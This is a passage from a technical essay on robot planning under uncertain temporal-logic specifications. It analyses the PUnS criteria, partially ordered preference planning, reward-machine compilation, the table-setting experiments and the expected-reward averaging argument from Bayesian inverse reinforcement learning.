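However, scoring a violation as −1 can make the agent prefer to do nothing. When Shah and colleagues turn the score into a reward for the planner, the agent receives 0 until every formula is decided. Suppose a robot believes that the first object it puts down must be the plate, the fork or the glass, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. Its best choice of object is the plate, which scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. If it can wait forever, it can do better by never putting anything down, because its reward stays at 0. This can happen whenever the best achievable p is below 0.5. Scoring a violation as 0 would remove the problem,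 since the plate would then earn 0.4.

The name "minimum regret" is also easy to misunderstand. The regret for a formula φ is the difference between v*(φ), the highest probability with which any policy could satisfy φ, and v(φ), the probability with which the chosen policy satisfies it. The average regret over the belief is

Σ P(φ) v*(φ) − Σ P(φ) v(φ).

The policy affects only the second sum, so the policy with the highest expected satisfaction also has the lowest average regret. But "minimax regret", which the PUnS paper mentions when discussing earlier work on robust policies, refers to the worst case. In the small world with conflicting goals, going to W2 has an average regret of only 0.2, but a regret of 1 if the person wanted the agent to visit W0. Going to W0 and W1 also has a worst-case regret of 1. Worst-case criteria, like minimum success rates for each goal, therefore can't distinguish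 between these two plans and become useful only when the agent may choose at random.

Maximum coverage depends on how the list is written. G ¬T0 ∧ F W2 is equivalent to ¬F T0 ∧ F W2. If the list for the conflicting goals contains both versions, going to W2 ties with going to W0 and W1, and a third version would make W2 the better choice. Expected satisfaction doesn't change, because the versions share the probability of 0.8. A planner can detect and merge equivalent formulas, but a learned belief may also contain many near-duplicates, such as formulas that differ only in one superfluous ordering rule, and maximum coverage counts each of them as much as a formula that has no variants.

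This matters even for the use that Shah and colleagues recommend. In the earlier example, three experts favor "plate first" and one favors "fork first". The poster describes maximum coverage as satisfying the largest set of unique formulas. On that reading there are only two formulas, so the three experts together have no more influence than the one. If each expert's formula counts separately, maximum coverage selects "plate first", but it then ranks executions exactly as expected satisfaction does with weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

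Despite the term "chance constrained", δ only determines which formulas stay on the list. It does not limit the robot's probability of failure the way a chance constraint in optimisation would. Suppose three incompatible goals have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and δ is 0.1. The planner keeps the first two, whose probabilities total 0.9, and then pursues the more likely one. Its plan fails with probability 0.5, five times δ. The probability of failure does stay within δ if one execution satisfies all the remaining formulas and the robot can carry it out reliably, as in the world with compatible goals.

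Trimming the list can also lead to a worse plan. Suppose goals A, B and C have probabilities 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, and B and C are compatible with each other but not with A. Pursuing B and C together succeeds with probability 0.6. At a risk level of 0.3, the planner drops C, compares A with B alone, and chooses A, which succeeds with probability 0.4.

A user who wants a real limit on failure can get one from expected satisfaction. The planner finds the highest achievable expected satisfaction, p, and compares it with 1 − δ, where δ is the highest probability of failure the user will accept. If p is lower than 1 − δ, no plan meets the limit, and the robot should either decline the task or ask a question before acting.

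### Ranking goals instead of weighing them

Some conflicts between goals don't come from uncertainty about what the person wants. Shah and Shah's early workshop paper, *Planning with Uncertain Specifications*, motivates its approach with a car on a narrow country road or in a cramped garage, where the driver can't follow every traffic rule but should follow as many as possible. Everyone knows which rules apply, so a probability for each rule would have no clear meaning. The driver needs to know which rules matter more, because simply counting the rules followed would treat crossing a painted line like ignoring a stop sign.

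Jie Fu's *Probabilistic Planning with Preferences over Temporal Goals* (2021) introduced a formal language for such rankings, and Fu and colleagues have worked on planning with them since. In *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (2023), Li, Rahmani and Fu assume that the user can rank all the goals. They turn the ranking into a dissatisfaction score and minimise its expected value. Fu and colleagues' other work on these rankings mostly concerns users who can't or won't rank every goal.

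Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024), in *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*, use the example of Bob, who has a robot bee to pollinate his garden. His tulips have a shorter life span than his daisies and orchids, so he distinguishes four outcomes:

- p₁: the bee pollinates the tulips first and then at least one other type of flower.
- p₂: it pollinates two types, starting with the daisies or the orchids.
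- p₃: it pollinates only the tulips.
- p₄: it pollinates only the daisies, only the orchids, or nothing.

Bob likes p₁ best and p₄ least, but he has no ranking for p₂ and p₃. His preferences form a partial order in which p₂ and p₃ are incomparable. This differs from indifference, where any small improvement to p₃ would make him prefer it to p₂. Incomparable outcomes may stay incomparable after such an improvement. A single number per outcome can't represent his preferences, because any two numbers are either equal or ranked.

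An execution may satisfy several goals at once, and Rahmani and colleagues judge it by the most preferred goals it satisfies. *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu, 2025) mentions a robot that could clean both the living room and the bedroom if its battery lasts, and whose user would rather have the living room clean. Users may not expect that, under Rahmani and colleagues' rule, cleaning both rooms is no better than cleaning the living room alone unless the user lists "both rooms" as a separate goal and ranks it higher. Expected satisfaction and maximum coverage would reward cleaning the second room without a separate goal.

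The ranking of outcomes doesn't yet say which policy is better, because rain, a wandering bird and a limited battery make the outcome of any policy uncertain. Rahmani and colleagues compare policies by their probabilities of reaching certain sets of outcomes. One policy dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every set, and more likely to reach at least one. They study three versions, which use different sets:

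| Order | Sets of outcomes for Bob's garden |
|---|---|
| Weak | {p₁}, {p₁, p₂}, {p₁, p₃} |
| Weak* | {p₁, p₂}, {p₁, p₃}, {p₁, p₂, p₃} |
| Strong | all four of these sets |

For each outcome, the weak order uses the set containing that outcome and everything at least as good. The weak* order uses the set of everything that is neither equally good nor worse. The strong order uses every set that meets one condition: if it contains an outcome, it also contains all the better ones.

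The versions can disagree completely. Rahmani and colleagues show this with four abstract outcomes whose ranking has the same shape as Bob's. In terms of the garden, their example compares these two policies:

| Policy | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Bold | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |

Both policies reach {p₁, p₂} with probability 0.5 and {p₁, p₃} with probability 0.3. The weak order also compares their probabilities of reaching {p₁}, which are 0.3 for the bold policy and 0 for the cautious one, so the bold policy dominates. The weak* order uses {p₁, p₂, p₃} instead of {p₁}. The cautious policy reaches that set with probability 0.8 and the bold policy with probability 0.5, so the cautious policy dominates. Under the strong order, neither dominates. The choice therefore depends on whether Bob cares more about a chance of the best outcome or about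 avoiding the worst one, which his ranking doesn't specify. The group's first paper on the method, *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (2022), used only the weak order.

To find a policy that no other policy dominates, Rahmani and colleagues give each set a weight and maximise the weighted sum of the probabilities. They did this in the garden for 1,000 random choices of weights per order. Under the weak order, with weights of 0.141, 0.541 and 0.318, the bee achieved p₂ with probability 0.81 and p₃ with probability 0.12. With weights of 0.428, 0.223 and 0.349, the probabilities were 0.01 and 0.74. Neither policy dominates the other. The probability of p₁ stayed below 0.25 in both cases because p₁ takes at least 12 steps and the battery lasts exactly 12, so any delay makes p₁ impossible.

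Using weights reintroduces the numbers that Bob declined to give. Under the weak order, an outcome's value is the sum of the weights of the sets that contain it. With equal weights, p₁ is worth 1, p₂ and p₃ are worth a third each, and p₄ is worth nothing. This is an ordinary utility function, in which p₂ and p₃ are equally good. The calculation has the same form as expected satisfaction under a belief over the three specifications "p₁", "p₁ or p₂" and "p₁ or p₃". But a belief's probabilities come from evidence and the teacher's answers can correct them, while the weights here come from a random number generator.

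Small changes in the garden can then determine what Bob gets. With equal weights and a bee that always flies where it intends to, the policy delivers p₃ with probability 0.70 and p₂ with probability 0.05. When each move reaches the intended cell with probability 0.7, the policy delivers p₂ with probability 0.82 and p₃ with probability 0.12. Bob never expressed a preference between the two. Computing several undominated policies and letting him choose is more faithful to his ranking. The latest version, Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu's *Preference-based probabilistic planning with partially-ordered temporal goals* (*Automatica*, 2026), keeps the three orders and has two case studies.

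Weights are unnecessary if the user only wants a guarantee. In *Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (2022), Kulkarni and Fu look for strategies that improve the best achievable outcome, either with certainty or with some positive probability. Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu extend the guarantee to games against an opponent with opposite preferences. They give rank 0 to the outcomes that nothing beats, rank 1 to the outcomes that nothing beats once those are removed, and so on. For Bob, p₁ has rank 0, p₂ and p₃ have rank 1, and p₄ has rank 2. Ranking p₂ and p₃ equally loses part of his preference, but the paper shows that the ranks are enough to find a strategy with the best guaranteed outcome.

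In *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), Rahmani and Fu learn both the goals and their ranking from a person who compares pairs of executions. For each pair, the person may prefer one, find them equally good, or call them incomparable. Most methods that train a reward function on human comparisons don't allow the last answer, because they assume a single number can rank all outcomes.

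Rahmani and Fu represent a preference as an automaton, a machine that reads an execution step by step and ends in a state with a place in the partial order. Deciding whether an automaton with at most k states fits a given set of comparisons is NP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case. Their algorithm finds the smallest correct automaton if the comparisons are informative enough. But it returns a single automaton with no measure of confidence, so a planner that relies on it can't account for other rankings that might also fit the comparisons.

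## Turning the belief into one planning problem

All four criteria score a finished execution. To choose actions during an execution, the robot needs to know which formulas it has already violated and what the others still require. Shah and colleagues build an automaton that tracks this for all the formulas at once and combine it with the model of the environment. The result is an ordinary MDP, so a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can search for the policy.

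### Progressing a formula

The basic operation is called progression. It takes a formula and the facts that hold at the current step, and returns the formula that the rest of the execution has to satisfy. Shah and colleagues use a set of rules by Bacchus and Kabanza. A proposition turns into "true" or "false", depending on the current facts. The connectives "and", "or" and "not" stay in place while the rules work on the parts they connect. For the temporal operators, with Prog(φ) standing for the progression of φ through the current step, the rules are:

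| Formula | What the rest of the execution has to satisfy |
|---|---|
| X φ | φ |
| F φ | Prog(φ) ∨ F φ |
| G φ | Prog(φ) ∧ G φ |
| φ U ψ | Prog(ψ) ∨ (Prog(φ) ∧ (φ U ψ)) |

The plate rule, for example, is ¬Bowl U Plate. If the plate is now in place, Prog(Plate) is true, so the formula becomes true and the robot no longer needs to track the rule. If the bowl is in place without the plate, Prog(Plate) and Prog(¬Bowl) are both false, so the formula becomes false and no later action can make it true. If the table is still empty, progression leaves the formula unchanged.

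If two different executions leave the same formula to satisfy, the requirements from then on are the same. The robot can therefore remember the remaining formula instead of its whole history.

### From one automaton per formula to one for the belief

The formulas that progression can produce from a given starting formula become the states of an automaton, and the facts at each step determine which state comes next. For the small table, φ₁ is G ¬Fork ∧ F Bowl ∧ (¬Bowl U Plate), with probability 0.3. Its automaton has four states:

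- φ₁ itself, at the start
- G ¬Fork ∧ F Bowl, once the plate is down
- G ¬Fork, once the bowl has followed
- false, if the bowl came first or the fork is on the table

The formula φ₂ = G ¬Fork ∧ F Bowl has probability 0.7, and its automaton needs only three states: φ₂ itself, G ¬Fork, and false.

To track both formulas, Shah and colleagues pair the states of the two automata. There are 4 × 3 = 12 pairs, but most of them can never occur. For example, no execution satisfies φ₁ and violates φ₂. The compiler therefore begins with the starting pair, works out which pairs can follow it, then which can follow those, and stops when it finds no new ones. This leaves five:

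| On the table so far | Left of φ₁ | Left of φ₂ | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | φ₁ | φ₂ | |
| the plate | G ¬Fork ∧ F Bowl | G ¬Fork ∧ F Bowl | |
| the plate, then the bowl | G ¬Fork | G ¬Fork | 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0 |
| the bowl, without the plate | false | G ¬Fork | −0.3 + 0.7 = 0.4 |
| the fork | false | false | −0.3 − 0.7 = −1.0 |

The execution ends when neither formula still requires something to happen, and the robot receives a reward only at that point. The numbers in the last column come from the expected satisfaction criterion, and another criterion would change only that column.

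The probabilities also appear only in that column. If a teacher's answer shifts the belief from 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.05 and 0.95, the robot can keep the automaton and recalculate three numbers, although it then has to plan again. Shah and colleagues also reuse the automaton for the robot's questions to the teacher, replacing only the reward function.

### Why the formulas must be safe or co-safe

In the third row of the table, both formulas have reduced to G ¬Fork, so the robot only has to keep the fork away. Shah and colleagues count such a formula as satisfied and end the execution there. The reward therefore doesn't cover anything the robot does afterwards, such as bringing a fork with the dessert.

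This works because the formulas are restricted to a safe part and a co-safe part joined by "and". The co-safe part may use "next", "eventually" and "until". The safe part may use "next", "always" and "release", which is similar to "until" except that the awaited event may never come. In both parts, "not" may apply only to single propositions. The automaton for such a formula is deterministic, and its final states are "true", "false" and what remains of the safe part.

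A standing request such as "whenever a glass is empty, refill it eventually" falls outside the restriction. Its formula is G(Empty → F Full), and nothing that happens during a finite dinner can prove that the robot satisfied or violated it. Progression would never reduce the formula to true or false, so the robot would never receive a reward.

Even a permitted formula can stay undecided, which prevents the agent from being rewarded for the others. In the small world with conflicting goals, the agent should visit W0 and W1 under maximum coverage, which satisfies two of the three formulas. But the third stays undecided until the agent visits W2, so the execution isn't over. If the agent then goes to W2, it violates the first two formulas and receives −1. If it stays away, it receives nothing, just as it would if it had never visited W0 or W1. The agent that Shah and colleagues trained did visit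 both, but an agent that chose at random between these two harmless corners would eventually do so too, so the result doesn't show that the reward was working as intended.

A simple fix is to give the robot an extra action that declares the task finished, and to count every formula still pending at that point as violated. Visiting W0 and W1 and then stopping would earn 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which matches the criterion.

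### A reward machine joined to the environment

The compiled automaton is a reward machine, a format for rewards that Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward machine as having a finite set of states, including a starting state and some terminal ones. At each step the machine reads which propositions are true, then one function determines its next state and another determines the reward. The automaton for φ₁ and φ₂ fits this definition, with five states and a reward of zero except on reaching one of the last three. Methods developed for reward machines therefore also work for a belief over formulas.

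The automaton knows nothing about grippers or cupboards, so it has to be joined to the environment. A state of the product MDP is a pair (x, q), where x is the state of the environment and q the state of the automaton. When the robot takes action a, the probability of moving from (x, q) to (x′, q′) is

- T(x′ | x, a), if the facts that are true in x′ take the automaton from q to q′
- 0 otherwise.

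All the randomness comes from the environment. If the robot tries to place the plate on an empty table and succeeds with probability 0.8, it moves to the pair "plate on the table, both formulas waiting for the bowl" with probability 0.8 and stays where it was with probability 0.2. The reward is Markov again because it depends only on the pair the robot reaches. A policy that depends only on x and q can therefore do as well as one that depends on the entire history.

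The product MDP does not model the robot learning about the task as it works. The state q records progress on each formula, and the probabilities of the formulas stay fixed until execution ends.

### Learning the policy

Shah and colleagues solve the product MDP with Q-learning, which doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. It stores a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, an estimate of the discounted reward the agent will collect if it takes a in s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it updates the estimate:

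Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′))

The learning rate α sets how far each new experience moves the old estimate. While training for the dinner table, the agent took a random action 30% of the time, so it kept trying alternatives to the action that currently looked best.

Because the automaton is known and deterministic, the agent can use one step to learn about automaton states it wasn't in. Suppose both φ₁ and φ₂ also require a glass. The robot lays the bowl, then the plate, then the glass, and receives 0.4 because it broke the plate rule. If it had laid the plate before the bowl, the table would have looked the same before the last step, and placing the glass would have earned 1. The agent can work this out without trying that order. It takes the observed change on the table, runs it through the automaton from every possible state q, and updates the estimate for each.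 These are called counterfactual updates, and they are valid because the physics of the table and the available actions don't depend on q.

Shah and colleagues trained agents with and without counterfactual updates on the dinner-table task, ten times each, and tested them on 50 executions after every training episode. The agents with counterfactual updates learned faster, and their performance varied less between training runs. The paper shows this in learning curves but doesn't quantify the speed-up. Needing less experience matters most when each step takes a real robot several seconds. Counterfactual updates may not reduce computation, because each step triggers an update for every state of the automaton.

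To turn the estimates into a stochastic policy, Shah and colleagues apply a softmax. The probability of action a in state s is

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σₐ′ exp(Q(s, a′)/τ),

where the temperature τ determines how strongly the policy favours the best action. On the small table with a reliable gripper and γ = 0.95, the correct values at the start are 0.95 for the plate (a reward of 1, one step later), 0.4 for the bowl and −1 for the fork. They give these probabilities:

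| Temperature | Plate first | Bowl first | Fork first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.06 | below 0.001 |
| 0.02 | almost 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Shah and colleagues used a temperature of 0.02 in the small world and 0.01 when they tested the dinner-table agents. At 0.01, if the estimates for two actions differ by 0.05, the robot is about 150 times as likely to choose the better one. It therefore varies its behaviour only when several actions are nearly tied, for example when it could lay either the knife or the spoon next.

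These ties depend partly on luck. Two orders may be equally good, but after finite training their estimates will differ slightly, and at this temperature a difference of 0.01 makes one action 2.7 times as likely as the other. Uncertainty about the formula doesn't require randomness either. Like every finite MDP with discounted rewards, the product MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, and the softmax adds variety to it.

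### What the compilation costs

The criterion determines how many of the 25 formulas in the dinner-table belief the compiler must include. The paper gives the size of the largest product MDP. The other three sizes come from the same calculation, which multiplies the number of automaton states by the 256 possible sets of objects in place.

| Criterion | Formulas | States of the automaton | States of the product MDP |
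|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 49,408 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 90,368 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 114,944 |
| Expected satisfaction | 25 | 3,025 | 774,400 |

With eight actions per state, the largest problem needs about 6.2 million Q-values. A desktop computer with 16 GB of memory was enough for all the experiments.

A formula that requires all eight objects and has one rule about their order gives an automaton with exactly 193 states, because the automaton has to remember which objects are already done and whether the rule has been broken. Of the 256 sets of objects, 64 contain the later object of the rule without the earlier one. That leaves 192 permitted sets, and one more state represents a violation. Adding a rule can make the automaton smaller. The true specification puts three objects in sequence, so only 128 sets are permitted, and its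 automaton has 129 states.

In the worst case, the size of the combined automaton grows exponentially with the number of formulas. If 25 formulas had 193 states each and nothing in common, there would be 193²⁵ combinations, a number with 58 digits. Even 25 simple formulas, each asking for a visit to a different place, would need 2²⁵, or about 34 million, states because the agent may have visited any subset of the places.

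The dinner-table formulas need only 3,025 states because they overlap. They concern the same eight objects, and most of them require the robot to place all eight. The automaton only has to record which objects are down and which formulas the robot has violated by placing objects in the wrong order. With 3,025 states for 256 sets of objects, each set has on average about twelve combinations of violated formulas. This suggests that the number of states depends less on how many formulas a belief contains than on how many different things they require.

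The figure of 774,400 also overstates the difficulty. If every formula requires all eight objects and the robot never takes one away, the remaining parts of the formulas determine which objects are on the table. Each automaton state then corresponds to one table state, except the one in which the robot has violated every formula, so at most about 3,300 of the 774,400 pairs could occur. On the small table, the robot can reach only six of the 8 × 5 = 40 pairs. A planner that built the product step by step from the starting pair would never generate the others, and most counterfactual updates are for pairs that can't occur.

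### Larger tasks, one formula at a time

A table of Q-values works when the state is a list of objects in place, but not when it is a camera image or the position of a moving robot, because there are too many possible states to list. Shah and colleagues expected their method to extend to continuous states but left this to future work. Since then, other researchers have trained neural networks that take a formula as part of their input, so one policy can carry out many tasks.

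*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) converts a formula into an automaton and searches it for ways to succeed, each a sequence of steps of the form "reach this while avoiding that". It trains a network on random sequences of this kind. Given a new formula, it picks the sequence with the highest estimated value and follows it, updating the automaton's state along the way. It never builds the product MDP. Its automata can also represent tasks that go on forever, such as visiting two regions again and again. PUnS excludes these tasks.

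In a grid world with letters to visit, the method succeeded 98% of the time on a formula whose automaton has 656 states. But the automaton's size is a poor predictor of difficulty. The success rate was 82% on a much shorter formula, which required the agent to avoid five letters until it had reached a sixth and then to reach a seventh. The method still has to construct the automaton first, and in the worst case its size is doubly exponential in the formula's length.

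DeepLTL struggles when many propositions can be true at once, because it lists every permitted combination separately. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, replace each list with a short Boolean formula. They trained both methods in a simulated warehouse on conditions that joined at most two propositions, then tested them on six tasks with conditions that joined three. Depending on the task, the new method succeeded in 77% to 97% of attempts and DeepLTL in 4% to 78%.

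Both papers define their goal with a probability distribution over formulas, which looks like a belief but does a different job. The distribution describes which tasks the agent may receive, and the agent always learns which one it has received before it acts. In PUnS, the agent has to act without being told. The two quantities are

- agent told the formula: Σ P(φ) max_π Pr(π satisfies φ)
- agent not told: max_π Σ P(φ) Pr(π satisfies φ)

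For the request to set the table "in the usual order", the first quantity is 1 and the second is 0.8.

A user could try to combine the belief's candidates into a single formula and give that to DeepLTL. Joining them with "and" works if one execution can satisfy them all, but no execution satisfies all three readings of "the usual order". Joining those readings with "or" would treat the fork as just as good a first object as the plate.

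More recent work also starts from one given formula. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for how well agents handle new formulas, defines the best policy as the one most likely to satisfy the formula it receives. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) combines a robot arm's separately learned behaviours so that the arm can follow formulas absent from its training data. *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (2026) gives a formula instead of a written command to a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements.

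When such methods use beliefs, the beliefs are about the world. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) plans under uncertainty about how the environment behaves, and Taheri and Aksaray build a product automaton from probabilities about where the regions are. None of these systems takes a belief over formulas as input. The literature is growing quickly, so one that does may exist, but it would be an exception.

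Reward machines offer a more direct route, because the compiled belief is already a reward machine. Li and colleagues train agents for any reward machine a user writes, including in a robot simulation where the agent sees only images. They first learn the labelling function from recordings labelled with the true propositions, so their method could supply the labelling function that PUnS assumes is given. However, it trains a new policy for each reward machine, and every answer from a teacher would produce a new reward machine.

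Commands with deadlines, such as "within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A", require more memory than an ordinary reward machine has. Both readings of this command are formulas of signal temporal logic. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) add clocks to the machine so that it can handle any formula of that logic. They again assume that the user supplies the right formula.

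*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) has the closest match to a belief. It runs several reward machines in parallel, gives each a weight, and adds up the weighted rewards. With one machine per formula and the probabilities as weights, the sum would be the expected satisfaction. The neural network receives the current state of each machine as a separate input, so the designer doesn't have to list the combinations of states in advance. Each machine can give its reward as soon as its own formula is decided, without waiting for the others. The designer would have to take back a reward only if the robot later broke the safe part of a formula that had already been rewarded.

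Gómez Ruiz and colleagues don't interpret their weights as probabilities. They tested the method on a grid world, a balancing pole and highway driving, none of which involved uncertainty about the task. The weights affect only the reward during training and are not an input to the network, so if a teacher's answer changes the belief, the robot has to train again.

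## Compared with planning for a single goal

Compiling a belief over 25 formulas produces a much larger automaton than compiling a single formula. To measure the benefit of planning with the whole belief, Shah and colleagues trained table-setting agents under three of their four criteria and checked the finished tables against the true specification, which the agents did not have.

### The table-setting experiment

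The agents had to place eight objects. The dinner plate, small plate and bowl had to go down in that order, and the other five could go down at any time. Shah and colleagues used the belief learned from 30 demonstrations because it was more uncertain than those learned from other numbers of demonstrations. This belief was 85% similar to the true specification, measured by shared clauses, but the true formula was only the fourth most probable.

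Each trained policy laid the table 20 times with a robot arm and 20,000 times in simulation:

| Criterion | Formulas used | Valid runs, robot (of 20) | Valid runs, simulation (of 20,000) | Violations, simulation | Distinct orders, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 12 | 9,920 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 20 | 19,987 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 20 | 19,995 | 5 | 4,253 |
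| Expected satisfaction | 25 | 20 | 19,997 | 3 | 1,962 |

The agent that planned for the most probable formula set the table incorrectly about half the time, because that formula lacks one of the true ordering rules. The size of the formula's automaton suggests that it has a single ordering rule. If that rule is "small plate before bowl", the table is valid whenever the dinner plate also goes down before the small plate. The formula gives no reason to place either plate first, so each would come first in about half of the runs, which likely explains the error rate.

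With three formulas instead of one, the error rate fell below 0.1%. This is surprising because at a risk level of 0.3 the planner keeps only the three most probable formulas, and the true one is not among them. Together, the three presumably contain all the true ordering rules, so a run that satisfies all three also satisfies the true formula. A planner can therefore behave correctly without the correct formula if the formulas it keeps contain all of that formula's rules between them and a single run can satisfy them all.

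The remaining differences in error rate are small. The difference between three violations and five could easily be due to chance, but the difference between three and thirteen is less likely to be, since two agents with the same error rate would differ by that much only about 2% of the time.

### How much of the variety was valid

Shah and colleagues call the number of distinct orders a policy's creativity, and they see a trade-off between creativity, the risk of violations and the amount of computation. But many of the distinct orders in the top row of the table are mistakes. Eight objects can be placed in 40,320 orders, of which 8!/3! = 6,720 are valid, so at least 3,495 of the 10,215 distinct orders produced by the most-likely agent must have been wrong. The true number is probably higher, because even if the agent had spread its 9,920 valid runs evenly over all the valid orders, it would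 have produced only about 5,180 of them, leaving about 5,000 wrong ones.

Nearly every order the other three agents produced was valid, so they can be compared by how many valid orders they covered. An agent choosing uniformly at random from the 6,720 valid orders would produce about 6,380 different ones in 20,000 runs. The chance-constrained agents produced at least 4,869 and 4,248, and the expected-satisfaction agent at least 1,959, or 29% of what the true specification allows. The 21 least probable formulas add ordering rules of their own, some of which are probably superfluous. The expected-satisfaction agent gets slightly more reward for obeying these rules, so it favours orders that follow them and covers less of the valid range. Uneven estimates from finite training may also have narrowed its range, since it had the largest table of Q-values to learn.

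The runs on the real robot are too few to show any of this. Every policy produced 20 distinct orders in 20 runs, but a policy that chose among only 1,962 equally likely orders would also do that 91% of the time.

Shah's doctoral thesis, *Interactive Robot Training for Complex Tasks* (2021), describes the method as flexible, because it generates distinct valid executions, and low in errors. Both claims fit the results. Errors fell because the planner took more rules into account. The variety in executions came from the softmax, and it shrank as the number of rules grew.

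The variety had one practical use. When something hid an object from view, the robot placed the other objects first and then waited for the hidden one. Shah and colleagues credit the stochastic policy for this. A deterministic policy whose state records only which objects are in place might have kept reaching for the hidden object, because that state would not have changed. If the state also recorded which objects the robot could see, a deterministic policy could have moved on to the next one just as well.

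All these figures come from one task, one belief and one softmax temperature, and apparently from one trained agent per criterion. Shah and colleagues also do not report results for an agent trained on the true formula. Such an agent would have shown how many slips and how much variety the softmax produces when the goal is certain.

### One averaged reward function

The experiment compares a belief with a single goal, but the belief turns out to be a single goal too, in a precise sense. Let R_φ(ξ) be the score of an execution ξ if φ is the intended formula: 1 if ξ satisfies φ, and −1 if it doesn't. A policy π produces the execution ξ with some probability P_π(ξ). Nobody tells the robot which formula is the intended one, so P_π(ξ) doesn't depend on φ. The expected score under the belief is then

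Σ_φ P(φ) Σ_ξ P_π(ξ) R_φ(ξ) = Σ_ξ P_π(ξ) [Σ_φ P(φ) R_φ(ξ)] = Σ_ξ P_π(ξ) R̄(ξ).

The derivation only changes the order of the two sums. The expression in square brackets, R̄, is the average of the candidates' scores for one execution, and is no longer tied to any particular formula. Maximising expected satisfaction therefore means planning for one known reward function, R̄.

In the example of the small table with the fork, the bowl and the plate, a customer could be certain about the task and assign a reward of 1 to the plate and then the bowl, a reward of 0.4 to the bowl alone, and a penalty of 1 to a fork on the table. These are exactly the values of R̄, so the best policy for this customer is also the best policy for the belief. As long as the robot learns nothing new during the task, the plan is the same whether 0.4 reflects uncertainty about the task or the known value of the bowl alone.

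The robot averages scores here, and averaging behaviour instead would be a mistake. Suppose the belief gives equal probability to two formulas, one requiring the glass to be on the left of the plate and the other on the right. Averaging the behaviours would put the glass in the middle, which violates both formulas and has an averaged score of −1, whereas putting it on either side has an averaged score of 0.

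R̄ also differs from the score for the most probable formula. In the earlier example with goals A, B and C, goal A was the most probable, but the averaged score was higher for pursuing B and C together. This difference is why the most-likely agent did so badly at the dinner table. Having a single goal didn't cause the poor result, since the agent with expected satisfaction also had one. If one order satisfies all 25 formulas, an agent could have planned for a single formula that joins them with "and", and its best executions would have been the same.

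The other three criteria sum the same scores with different weights, so each also amounts to planning for one reward function.

R̄ depends on the history of an execution, so the robot has to plan on the product MDP, where a deterministic policy is optimal. As long as the criterion is a weighted sum, the robot therefore has no reason to act at random, even when it is uncertain about the specification.

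### One attempt at an ambiguous request

The request to set the table "in the usual order" shows what random behaviour can cost. The plate goes first with probability 0.8, the fork with 0.15 and the glass with 0.05, and the robot has one attempt. If it starts with these objects with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, it does what the person wanted with probability

0.8 q₁ + 0.15 q₂ + 0.05 q₃.

A robot that always starts with the plate succeeds with probability 0.80. If it instead chooses its first object at random, with the probabilities in its belief, it succeeds with probability 0.8² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.665, which is 13.5 percentage points lower. Random choice does worse because the robot will start with the fork when the person wanted the plate far more often than it will start with the fork when the person wanted the fork.

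The same holds for longer tasks. Acting at random is equivalent to drawing one of several fixed plans. The expected score is the average of those plans' scores, so it can't be higher than the best plan's score. It can equal that score if the robot draws only from plans that are tied for best. At the dinner table, the robot can place either the knife or the spoon first, so varying their order doesn't lower its expected score.

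### Beliefs over ordinary reward functions

Ramachandran and Amir proved the averaging argument for ordinary Markov rewards before PUnS, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from the behaviour of an expert who is pursuing it. The behaviour rarely identifies a single reward function. In their example, an expert prefers an action that can lead to any of three states, and a high reward in any one of them would explain the choice. They therefore use Bayes' rule to maintain a probability distribution over reward functions, assuming that the expert takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(αQ*(s, a)), where Q* is the action's value under the reward function in question and α expresses how much they trust the expert's skill.

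The value of a fixed policy is the sum, over all states, of the expected discounted number of visits to each state times its reward. The visits depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward function, so the value is linear in the rewards. The policy with the highest expected value is therefore the best policy for the mean reward function. Rewards are more convenient than formulas in one respect, because the average of two Markov rewards is still one number per state and the planner needs no additional memory.

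Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem in terms of losses. For every starting state they take the gap between the best achievable value and the value of the chosen policy, and they combine these gaps with a norm. They claim the result for every p-norm, but their proof supports it only for p = 1, the plain sum of the gaps. Suppose there are two rooms with one choice in each, and two equally likely reward functions, R and R′:

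| Room | Option | Loss under R | Loss under R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | a | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | b | 0 | 1.1 |
| Hall | c | 0 | 1 |
| Hall | d | 1.1 | 0 |

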